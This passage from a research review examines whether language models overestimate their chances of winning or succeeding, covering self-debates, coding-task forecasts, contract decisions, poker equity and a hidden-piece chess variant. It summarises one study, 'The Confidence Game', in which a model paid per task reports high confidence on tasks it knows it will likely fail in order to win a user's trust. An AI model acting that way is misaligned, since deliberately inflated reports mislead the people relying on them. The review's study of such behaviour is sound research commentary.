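Prasad and Nguyen did not break the bets down by side, so readers cannot check whether the Opposition debaters' bets reflected their advantage. But their totals show that in 37 of the debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning above 75%. The Proposition won only 17 debates altogether, so it won at most 46% of those 37.

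That calculation relies on the strong assumption that the judges' majority verdicts were correct. But for the Proposition to have deserved to win 75% of those 37 debates, the judges would have had to wrongly deny it at least 11 wins while giving it no undeserved ones.

### Why the self-debates carry most of the weight

Prasad and Nguyen respond to doubts about the judges by arguing that the self-debates don't need any, because the correct average is 50% whoever wins. They are right, and the same argument addresses other objections. If the motions favour the Opposition, or the model argues better for views it holds, one copy's chance of winning rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. If a debater thinks the judges might declare a draw, its forecast of winning should be lower, which makes the observed averages look worse.

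The self-debates also remove differences in ability, which could justify some of the high forecasts models made against different models. Each model should expect to win half its debates against a copy of itself, but nine of the ten gave opening forecasts above 50%.

Self-debates can't measure discrimination. A model that bets 20 points too high on average might still bet more in the debates it goes on to win, but to check this, researchers would need trustworthy debate results or a game whose rules determine the winner.

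The test also covers only six motions, all about public policy and all debated in the same three-round format. Each model's bets on the same motion probably resemble one another, so the sixty debates provide less evidence than sixty independent ones would. The overall excess is large enough to remain convincing despite this, but smaller differences, such as the three-point gap between the opening averages with and without self-criticism, may not be.

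### Advocates who were asked to bet

The self-debates don't remove the influence of the prompts, which both copies shared. Prasad and Nguyen instructed the models to argue their assigned side and win the debate, and each bet came immediately after a speech arguing that side. A model that keeps speaking as an advocate will describe its case as strong. The high bets could then reflect how well the model kept to its role, and the same model might forecast more realistically when nobody has asked it to argue.

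Keeping the bets private weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A person can drop a show of confidence in private, but a model writes both its speeches and its private notes under the same instructions. The variant with a third-person view was meant to avoid this problem, with the limits described above. The agents that reviewed finished code patches, covered in the first section, had no side to defend and were still far too confident. So models can overestimate their success without defending a side, though doing so may still add to the error in debates.

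The objection makes little difference for some purposes. A company that uses a model to negotiate or argue a case will also instruct it to advocate, and may then ask it whether to settle. That model will be in much the same position as these debaters when it makes its forecast. But the 73% and 83% figures are averages for advocates who had just finished speaking, so they are not a general measure of how much models overrate themselves.

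The prompts describe the bet in dollars, so a model might respond to associations with gambling as well as to the question about its chances. Its bet would then be lower than its estimated probability of winning if it were cautious, and higher if it were reckless. Prasad and Nguyen did not repeat the debates with a plain question such as "What is the probability that you will win?", which would have shown how much the dollar wording matters.

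### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026, although repeating the self-debates would take little compute, with no judges to run. Later research on related questions gives some idea of what has and has not changed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models from the end of 2025 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on the outcome of future events. All of these newer models were still overconfident. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a typical gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The gap was almost 40 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%. The models had no stake in the events, so the results don't show how they would forecast their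 own chances in a debate.

The closest recent work on debates between copies is *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* by Li, Liu and Yuen (2026). They cite Prasad and Nguyen, but they measured how answers changed and did not ask the models to forecast wins. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately, discussed it for three rounds and answered again. In 6,925 debates, a correct majority turned into a wrong one 253 times. Corrections were far more common. Skipping every discussion and keeping the first vote would have prevented 251 of those failures but lost 804 corrections.

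Copies of a model can respond to each other's arguments, and doing so improves their answers more often than it worsens them. Li and colleagues' models could change sides if they found an opponent's point convincing, whereas Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to defend the same position to the end. These debaters had to rebut even a convincing point and then say how likely they were to win, which may be part of the reason their confidence kept rising.

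## Experiments that make failure costly or change how the question is put

The debaters could not turn down a debate they expected to lose. Other researchers have let models decline work, penalized them for mistakes or changed the wording of the question. Most of these experiments involve succeeding at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests, rather than beating an opponent.

The step from forecast to decision is the main thing that carries over to contests. A model that must accept or decline a risky contract faces much the same calculation as a player deciding whether to enter a tournament. The size of the error carries over less well because opponents, unlike programming tasks, adapt. In a debate, researchers can also work out what the average forecast should be from the number of winners, but for programming tasks they have to let the models attempt the work.

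### Forecasts made before any work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments of this kind. In the first, they asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. The prompt warned that the model might have to solve the task later, and that failing would then be very costly. The models attempted the same tasks separately. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting.

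Even with the warning, all the models, from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, expected to solve more tasks than they did. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated themselves less, but the other two families showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The experiment had no version without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning lowered the forecasts.

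Newer models make the same error. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their chances of success before tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it trained further for terminal work. Each model attempted each task 32 times, which estimates its real chance of success much better than a single attempt would.

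| Model | Success rate, easier set | Forecast too high by | Success rate, harder set | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models' forecasts were already too high on the easier set, but on the harder set they fell by most of the amount that the success rates did. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its average forecast by about 22.

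Errors on some individual tasks were larger than the averages. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task about login tokens for a web connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Even GLM-5.2's forecasts were not very useful overall. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.20 or better by predicting its own average success rate for every task.

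### Contracts that a model could decline

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, the model played a software contractor trying to maximise its profit. It received nine programming contracts one after another, and for each it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing.

If the chance of success is *p*, accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. A model maximizing average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. Suppose it forecasts 70% but succeeds at such contracts only 45% of the time. The forecast implies an average gain of 2 × 0.70 − 1 = $0.40 per contract, but the model loses an average of $0.10. Accepting is the right decision given that forecast, but with an accurate forecast the model would have declined.

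The same error could lead a model to enter contests at a loss. In the self-debates, the average opening forecast was a 64.1% chance of winning. At those odds, an even-money $1 bet on beating its own copy would appear to be worth about $0.28, but the real chance is 50%, so the bet is worth nothing. A model that acted on the forecast would pay a 20-cent entry fee and lose 20 cents on average each time.

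Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that no model could profit by treating them all alike. They took 271 tasks that every model then in the study had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and average $0.50 per contract offered. Borderline tasks would probably have been harder to tell apart, which would have made the test more difficult.

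The prompt included earlier contracts and the results of those the model had accepted. According to the instructions, if the model had accepted a contract and failed, it had been overconfident and should be more careful.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the right proportion, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. So some models do respond to failure, unlike the chatbots that Carnegie Mellon University described, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

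The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell only somewhat and became no better at separating solvable from unsolvable tasks. It could still earn more because its forecasts already contained some information that it had not been using. If a model accepts only the half of the contracts with its highest forecasts, and 65% of those succeed, it earns 0.5 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = $0.15 per contract offered, compared with nothing if it accepts them all.

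It is less clear why the models accepted fewer contracts. The abstract of a shorter version of the work, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributes the better results to increased risk aversion. The full paper suggests that the models were cautious throughout, so a small fall in their forecasts pushed many contracts below the level they required. Either way, little of the improvement came from better discrimination.

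### Whether the forecasts or the choices were at fault

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and that the poor decisions came from forecasts that were too high. To check this, they grouped the decisions by how much profit the model had made so far. Within each group, they found the forecast cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions.

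They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. At the cut-off *p*, a model with wealth *w* should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility *u* satisfies:

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Barkan and colleagues found that utility rose with wealth for every model, and they count this as a sign of rationality. But the equation can be rearranged:

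*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) · (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1))

For any cut-off between 0 and 1, each extra dollar adds utility if the previous one did. The calculation would therefore have given a rising utility in any case, so the evidence is how well the cut-offs fit the decisions.

That evidence is good but has two weaknesses. The models wrote the forecast and the decision on the same line, so the decision may have followed from the number just written rather than from an earlier judgment. A very low cut-off will also fit the choices of almost any model that accepts nearly everything. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's stated forecast predicted its choice well when a win and a loss were worth the same amount.

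All the models were risk-averse, which in this calculation means that they required better than even chances. This caution can hide overconfidence, so a model that declines a difficult contest may still have overestimated its chances. For example, a model that overestimates every chance by 25 points and accepts only when its estimate is above 75% makes the same choices as an accurate model that accepts above 50%.

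Models' choices seem to stop following their forecasts when the penalty for failure exceeds the reward for success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of *λ*, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least *λ* / (1 + *λ*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

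The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because a larger penalty doesn't make a question harder. They should have abstained more often as the penalty grew, but they kept answering nearly everything. On a set of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave an average confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should have abstained on most of them. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.69. It would have scored about zero if it had acted on its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

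These results are compatible with those of the contract experiment, which had only one payoff, told the models to decline when unsure and showed them how they had done. But they limit what that experiment can tell us about contests. A model that forecasts a 70% chance of winning should accept an even bet and refuse one in which a loss costs ten times what a win earns, but Wang and colleagues' models might well have accepted both.

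### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 longer programming tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The instructions said the researchers would evaluate the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task, so the models had good reason to be candid when a task was going badly.

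The Claude Sonnet models nevertheless became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination first improved and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the others, and the gap narrowed. Models using extended reasoning did no better than the rest. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, showed significantly better discrimination after the work than at the first step.

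Kaddour and colleagues, whose work the first section introduced, had a second agent running on the same model make the forecasts. Their average forecasts for three models were:

| When the second agent forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
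| On reading the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| On looking for bugs in the patch | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were the worst. Before starting work, it expected to succeed almost every time. After reading the finished patches, it gave them a 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% did. Across all models and methods, errors tended toward overconfidence, with 62% of forecasts for failed attempts at 70% or higher and only 11% of forecasts for successful attempts below 30%.

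The forecasts from Kaddour and colleagues' forecaster fell during the work, whereas those of the Sonnet models and the debaters rose. One possible reason is that the forecaster was watching someone else's unfinished work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion, while the debaters and Barkan and colleagues' agents were judging their own work as they did it. But the tasks and models also differed, and nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

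The forecasts fell by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so they were little use for telling which attempts would fail. The average forecast did move closer to the actual success rate, and Claude's fell below it. Confidence rose again when a reviewer saw only the finished patch, from 17% to 61% in Claude's case.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.55 after, and Gemini's was 0.53 and 0.51. The differences could be due to chance, but it is surprising that seeing the solution didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting that it had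 no way to look up. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. A similar comparison would be useful in contests, where a model could forecast the same game from each side.

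### Looking for bugs before forecasting

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search for bugs before giving a forecast, which lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. One patch that failed was a one-line change to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because it matched the code around it. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

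The instruction seems to have lowered GPT's forecasts for all patches without making it better at spotting bad ones. Its forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on those that failed, so a statistical correction could have had the same effect. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These two models may have found relevant faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The search cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

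All three models were still overconfident afterwards. Claude came closest to the truth, but its Brier score of 0.26 was worse than the 0.20 it would have got by always forecasting its own success rate. Asking debaters to consider how they might lose also had a limited effect, as the previous section described. Unlike a reviewer, who can check a suspected bug against the code, a player has to guess what an opponent will do.

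### Playing for invented money

A new wording or incentive can change a model's belief about its chances, the number it reports or the choice it makes. Researchers can usually infer the belief only from the number and the choice.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether betting would improve models' forecasts about other models. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In half the runs, the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 invented coins on each prediction, at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

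Models that bet were 81.5% accurate, compared with 79.1% for those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). Between the first and last of four rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 points for the models that bet and 2.9 points for the others. The models that bet finished about 5 points ahead, but part of their larger gain came from starting 4 points behind.

The betting models may mostly have learned which answering models were good. They were correct 87.2% of the time in the last round, and they would have been correct 86.2% of the time by using only each answering model's overall record and always betting that the strong ones would be right and the weak ones wrong.

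Larger bets were more often correct. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins were right. This is partly because later rounds had both larger funds and more accurate predictions. With 150 bets in a round, the starting fund allowed an average stake of less than 7,000 coins, while the average fund in the last round allowed nearly 29,000. But even in the last round only 87% of predictions were right, so the size of the largest bets must have carried some extra information about whether they were correct.

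The experiment gave the models a new way to report confidence and may have changed their predictions slightly. It can't show whether their underlying confidence changed, because the models that didn't bet gave only yes-or-no predictions. The bets also rank the predictions by confidence without giving probabilities. A model with limited coins should bet the most on the predictions it is surest of, whether it thinks they are 80% or 99% likely to be right.

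No published study appears to have varied the stakes of a contest while asking the players for their chances of winning. The closest is *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which varied the prizes in matching pennies, a game where two players each secretly pick one of two options. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. Making the prizes ten times larger changed how often a model picked an option by at most 4.4 points on average. In theory it should change nothing, because scaling every prize equally leaves the best strategy the same.

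Some individual results changed much more, but without any trend. In one version of the game, Google's Gemma 4 picked "Left" 21% of the time for a base prize of $10, 40% for $100 and 25% for $1,000. The amount seems to have affected its choices the way a small change in wording would, not as an incentive. These results cover only choices, so they don't show whether a larger prize would change a model's confidence of winning.

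### Personas, and odds worded as gains or losses

Playing a character can change the confidence a model reports without changing how well it performs. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three older models to answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models reported more confidence as experts and less as laypeople, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

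When a model plays a layperson, it lowers its forecast but answers as well as before. The low forecast isn't unreasonable in itself, since a real layperson would do badly, but it is inconsistent with the model's performance. Calling a model a champion debater in a prompt might therefore raise its win forecast without increasing its wins, though the experiment didn't include an opponent.

Xu and colleagues also found that models were less overconfident when they didn't have to answer first. When GPT-4o answered 100 short factual questions, ten at a time, and then estimated how many it had got right, it estimated 78% but got 36%. When it estimated how many it could answer without answering them first, it estimated 25%, and it again got 36% when tested separately. The second estimate was too low but much closer. On easy questions, skipping the answers sometimes made the forecasts worse, because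 the models became underconfident. The debaters always forecast just after making their case, which could have caused some of their optimism.

Models can also give different advice on the same odds when the wording changes. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about important decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of each gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

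The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% switched directly between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain, when the model read about the chance of success, to no, when it read about the chance of failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues first had the odds put into a standard form, and the rate of changes fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

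Here the choice changed while the stated probability stayed the same. The models also rated their confidence in their advice about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale when the prompt described the chance of failure. Those ratings measured confidence in a recommendation rather than forecasts of success. To test forecasts, researchers could ask one group of models for their chance of winning a game without draws and another group for their chance of losing it. The two averages should add up to 100%.

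### A model that gains by being trusted

A competitor may want to seem stronger than it believes it is, for example to attract backers or get a better settlement. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a similar incentive in an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to give it the task. If the agent gets the task, the result affects how much the user trusts it in the next round.

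Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty can't be a stable outcome of this game when the reports matter. If users believed that every high report was honest, they would attribute any failure to bad luck. An agent that expected to fail could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Because the prompt supplied the true chances, a mistaken belief can't explain these claims. In situations where the model's incentives should, in theory, have led it to exaggerate every time, it did so only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would trust it.

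In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. When asked directly, outside the game, it gave an average confidence of 82.2% and got 72.6% right, a gap of 9.6 points. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less informative. It was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. Of the answers to which the model gave at least 90% confidence, 86.8% were right outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

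## Chess and poker: beliefs stated during play and checked against the game

The rules of chess and poker decide who won, whereas researchers can check a debater's forecast only against a judge's opinion. In chess and poker, researchers can also estimate each player's chances during the game, by using a chess program to evaluate every position or a simulation to deal out the rest of a poker hand a thousand times.

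These running estimates are useful because the result of one game is weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate. Suppose a player forecasts a 70% chance of winning in positions where the true chance is 59%. Researchers would need results from about 80 separate games to show that the 11-point difference wasn't luck. If they know the true chance in each position, they can see the error immediately.

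No published study appears to have used this advantage to test whether models forecast their own wins accurately. Existing studies score narrower beliefs about a chess position, a poker hand or the location of a hidden piece.

### From a chess evaluation to a chance of winning

Chess programs such as Stockfish measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers when White is ahead. The chess website Lichess converts this figure into a percentage:

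Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

This simplifies to 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). If White is one pawn ahead, the exponent is −0.368 and e^(−0.368) is 0.692, so White's chance is 100 / 1.692, or about 59%. A lead of two pawns gives 68%, three gives 75% and four gives 81%.

White's and Black's percentages always add up to 100%, with no separate percentage for a draw, so each is closer to an expected score than to a chance of winning outright.

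The chance of winning from a given lead also depends on who is playing. Lichess bases its curve on games between strong players, rated about 2300. In a post on the site titled *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user pointed out that Stockfish's documentation gives a very different curve, in which a one-pawn lead means about a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of drawing, for an expected score of about 75%. Both curves could be right for different players, since the best players seldom lose when they are a pawn ahead.

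*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lichess formula to every move in language models' games and counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, on 4.2%. A one-pawn lead means little when a player blunders as often as GPT-4.1-mini. The formula also doesn't account for games lost by failing to follow the instructions for choosing a move, which is how models without extended reasoning lost 71.9% of their games against a randomly moving opponent.

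Stockfish's evaluation also doesn't account for a difference in strength between the players. In the Game Arena chess games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the models' average chances, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluations, stayed roughly even early on and separated in the middle of the game. But their ratings put Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1,203 points above Claude Haiku 4.5, which implies an expected score above 99% for Gemini before either has moved. If Gemini forecast a 99% chance at the start of a game between them, the forecast would be accurate, even though the engine's figure would be near 50%.

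### Judging a position without playing it

In some tests, models evaluate chess positions without playing the game. In *ChessQA* (2025), models estimate Stockfish's evaluation by choosing from −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns. Each answer is a coarse forecast, since these options correspond on the Lichess curve to chances of 19%, 32%, 50%, 68% and 81% for White.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked models for both an evaluation and a win probability, and included pairs of positions with White and Black swapped. In one pair, Stockfish put White 447 centipawns behind before the swap and 425 ahead after it, which correspond to win chances of about 16% and 83% on the Lichess curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave White a 15% chance in both positions.

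The swap allows the same kind of check as a debate between copies. White's chance after the swap should equal Black's chance before it, so the two figures for White should add up to about 100%, but Claude's added up to 30%. Kimi K2 Turbo also gave the same evaluation twice. DeepSeek Chat correctly reversed its evaluation, from −150 to +150, but underestimated the advantage both times. The pair illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how often models make it.

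Neither test gives the model a side to play, so neither can show whether it is optimistic about its own chances. Researchers could test for this by showing a model the same position twice, telling it once that it is playing White and once that it is playing Black. If it gave White a 60% chance of winning in the first case and 45% in the second, the 15-point difference would come from which side it was told it was playing.

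### Stated equity in poker

Estimating their chances during a hand helps poker players decide whether a bet is worth calling. In *Poker Arena*, models wrote two or three sentences of private reasoning with each action. Singla and colleagues searched this text for claims about equity, the share of the pot a hand would win on average, and compared them with a simulation that randomly completed the hand 1,000 times.

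Players often describe a hand in words, which the scoring program converted into numbers:

| Description | Equity assigned |
|---|---|
| Monster | 85% |
| Strong | 70% |
| Marginal | 50% |
| Weak | 30% |
| Nothing, or air | 15% |

The prediction-accuracy score combines the equity claims with two other measures:

Score = 0.40 × H + 0.40 × (1 − min(E / 0.5, 1)) + 0.20 × R

*H* is the share of hand descriptions, such as "two pair", that are correct. *E* is the average size of the error in stated equity. *R* is the share of reasoning texts that use terms associated with an opponent's possible hands, such as "range" or "blocker".

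If a model names 80% of its hands correctly, misjudges its equity by 20 points on average and uses one of the terms half the time, its score is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.66.

The total score is a poor measure of how accurately a model estimates its chances. A model with perfect equity estimates scores 0.6 if it names half its hands correctly and never uses the listed terms. A model whose estimates are off by 50 points also scores 0.6 if its hand names and vocabulary are perfect. Singla and colleagues interpret a score of 0.7 as including equity estimates within about 25 points on average. If the true equities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model could match that accuracy by always answering 50%.

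The reference figures have problems too. With 1,000 random deals, chance adds an error of only about 1.6 points, but converting words to percentages can add much more. A player might reasonably call a hand "strong" at 60% or at 80%, and the program would record a 10-point error in either case.

The simulated equity also depends on which cards the simulation gives the opponents. In one hand, Grok 4 held an ace and an eight, had made no pair, and called its hand "air". It was still ahead of DeepSeek, which held a king and a jack. After the fourth shared card, only six of the 44 remaining cards would have given DeepSeek the better hand, so Grok had an 86% chance of winning if both stayed in. Singla and colleagues treated Grok's play as a bluff, which under their rules requires a simulated equity below 35%, so their simulation doesn't seem to have used DeepSeek's real cards. Not using them is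 fairer to Grok, which couldn't see them, but dealing random cards leaves out the information in DeepSeek's bets.

Singla and colleagues present a correct statement by Kimi K2 as an example of a model's mistake. Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, with three more hearts among the shared cards, and wrote that it had a flush. Five hearts make a flush, but the researchers describe the hand as an incomplete flush with about 35% equity against a pair. It would have won at least 84% of the time against any single pair.

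### Accuracy and winning at the same table

Singla and colleagues show each model's prediction-accuracy score only in a chart. They do give some figures for a related measure, factual accuracy, which includes the same check of hand names along with pot odds and other facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.74 and Kimi K2 lowest at 0.60. The results at the table were:

| Model | Hands won | First places in 50 sessions | Chips gained or lost |
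|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 14 | +15,730 |
| Grok 4 | 19.0% | 8 | +3,705 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 9 | −1,060 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.6% | 5 | −937 |
| Qwen3-max | 13.0% | 7 | −2,785 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% | 4 | −2,095 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3% | 3 | −12,558 |

Gemini was the most accurate about the facts of the game but won only half as many hands as Claude. Caution could explain this, because a cautious player folds most hands, and Singla and colleagues describe Gemini as the most cautious of the seven models. However, they report contradictory figures for how often it chose to enter a pot, 14.8% overall but at least 26% from every seat.

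Estimating equity is a different skill from forecasting a win, because equity ignores the chance that an opponent will fold. A player with weak cards and a convincing bet can truthfully report both a low equity and a high chance of taking the pot. DeepSeek, for example, eventually folded the better-looking hand to Grok's bluff.

### Which way the poker errors run

The equity part of the score ignores the direction of the error. A model that always overestimates its equity by 20 points gets the same score as one that always underestimates it by 20, so the results can't show whether the players were optimistic.

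In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined models' reasoning in two simpler forms of two-player poker. In one example, GPT-4o considered a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although an equity calculator put the hand's equity at about 60%. If "weak" means 30%, as in *Poker Arena*, GPT-4o underestimated it by about 30 percentage points.

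GPT-4.1-mini also rated 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2 for factual correctness. In limit Texas hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.30 and o4-mini 1.65. Over 100 games against each of four conventional poker programs, Qwen lost an average of about 206 chips per opponent and o4-mini about 42. At these extremes, the model with the higher factual score lost less, but these ratings don't record the direction of errors either. GPT-4.1-mini also rated its own reasoning, and gave it the highest factual score in the other game.

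Dai and colleagues found that models' actions sometimes contradicted their own assessments. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning described a ten and a three as a poor hand and folding as the best move, but the model then raised. Such a raise could look like overconfidence to anyone who saw only the bets.

The GPT-4o and Grok examples both suggest pessimism, but two hands chosen to illustrate other points don't establish a tendency. Singla and colleagues could test for one with their existing data, which includes 9,115 actions and the reasoning recorded with them. They would need to average the signed difference, stated equity minus simulated equity. Ideally, they would report estimates given as numbers separately from those given in words, and check whether models mention their equity mainly with hands they rate as strong.

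### A hidden piece in chess

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of overconfidence during a game, although the overconfidence is about a hidden fact, not the result. Joshi invented a form of chess in which each player has a Regent, a piece whose capture loses the game. The king starts as the Regent. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer this status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves.

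On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each. The software recorded every transfer, so Joshi could check these beliefs after the game. The opponent was a simple rule-based program.

The main tests used Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 80 games. Joshi looked at captures of pieces that the model had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. A calibrated player would be right in at least half of these cases. The model was right in 1 of 62, with none of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second.

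Across all its captures, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, about seven times worse than the 0.0203 for a uniform guess that gave every remaining enemy piece the same chance. With twelve pieces left, the uniform guess gives each an 8.3% chance of being the Regent, so capturing an ordinary piece adds a squared error of 0.007. If a model is 90% sure that the same piece is the Regent, the error is 0.81.

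Captured pieces are an unrepresentative sample, because players usually lose pieces that were open to attack and are less likely to leave the Regent exposed. Nearly all captured pieces are therefore ordinary, which favours any forecaster that gives low probabilities and makes the uniform guess look very good.

This selection effect explains some of the gap in scores, but it doesn't justify the model's confidence. The board showed which pieces were open to attack, and the model should have treated that as evidence that they weren't the Regent. If it had used the visible board properly, its probabilities would also have been calibrated for the captures it chose.

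Joshi also scored the beliefs on every turn, whether or not the model captured anything, which avoids the selection effect. Once the players could have moved their Regents, the model still did worse than a uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

The model may have had little chance of finding the Regent. Once transfers became possible, no method Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The opposing program timed its transfers almost at random. The model was confident when, given the evidence, it should have spread its probability over many pieces.

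### How far the result extends beyond one model

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a poor representative of language models. Joshi acknowledges that a separate benchmark ranked it the worst calibrated of fifteen models by a wide margin, but argues that a generally miscalibrated model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of this model's excess Brier score at capture came from the high-confidence cases. This doesn't show that the problem is specific to hidden information, because the Brier score squares errors, which would concentrate the excess in those cases for any model that was occasionally very sure of something rare.

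The smaller tests of other models are more helpful:

| Model | Confident captures that were right | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
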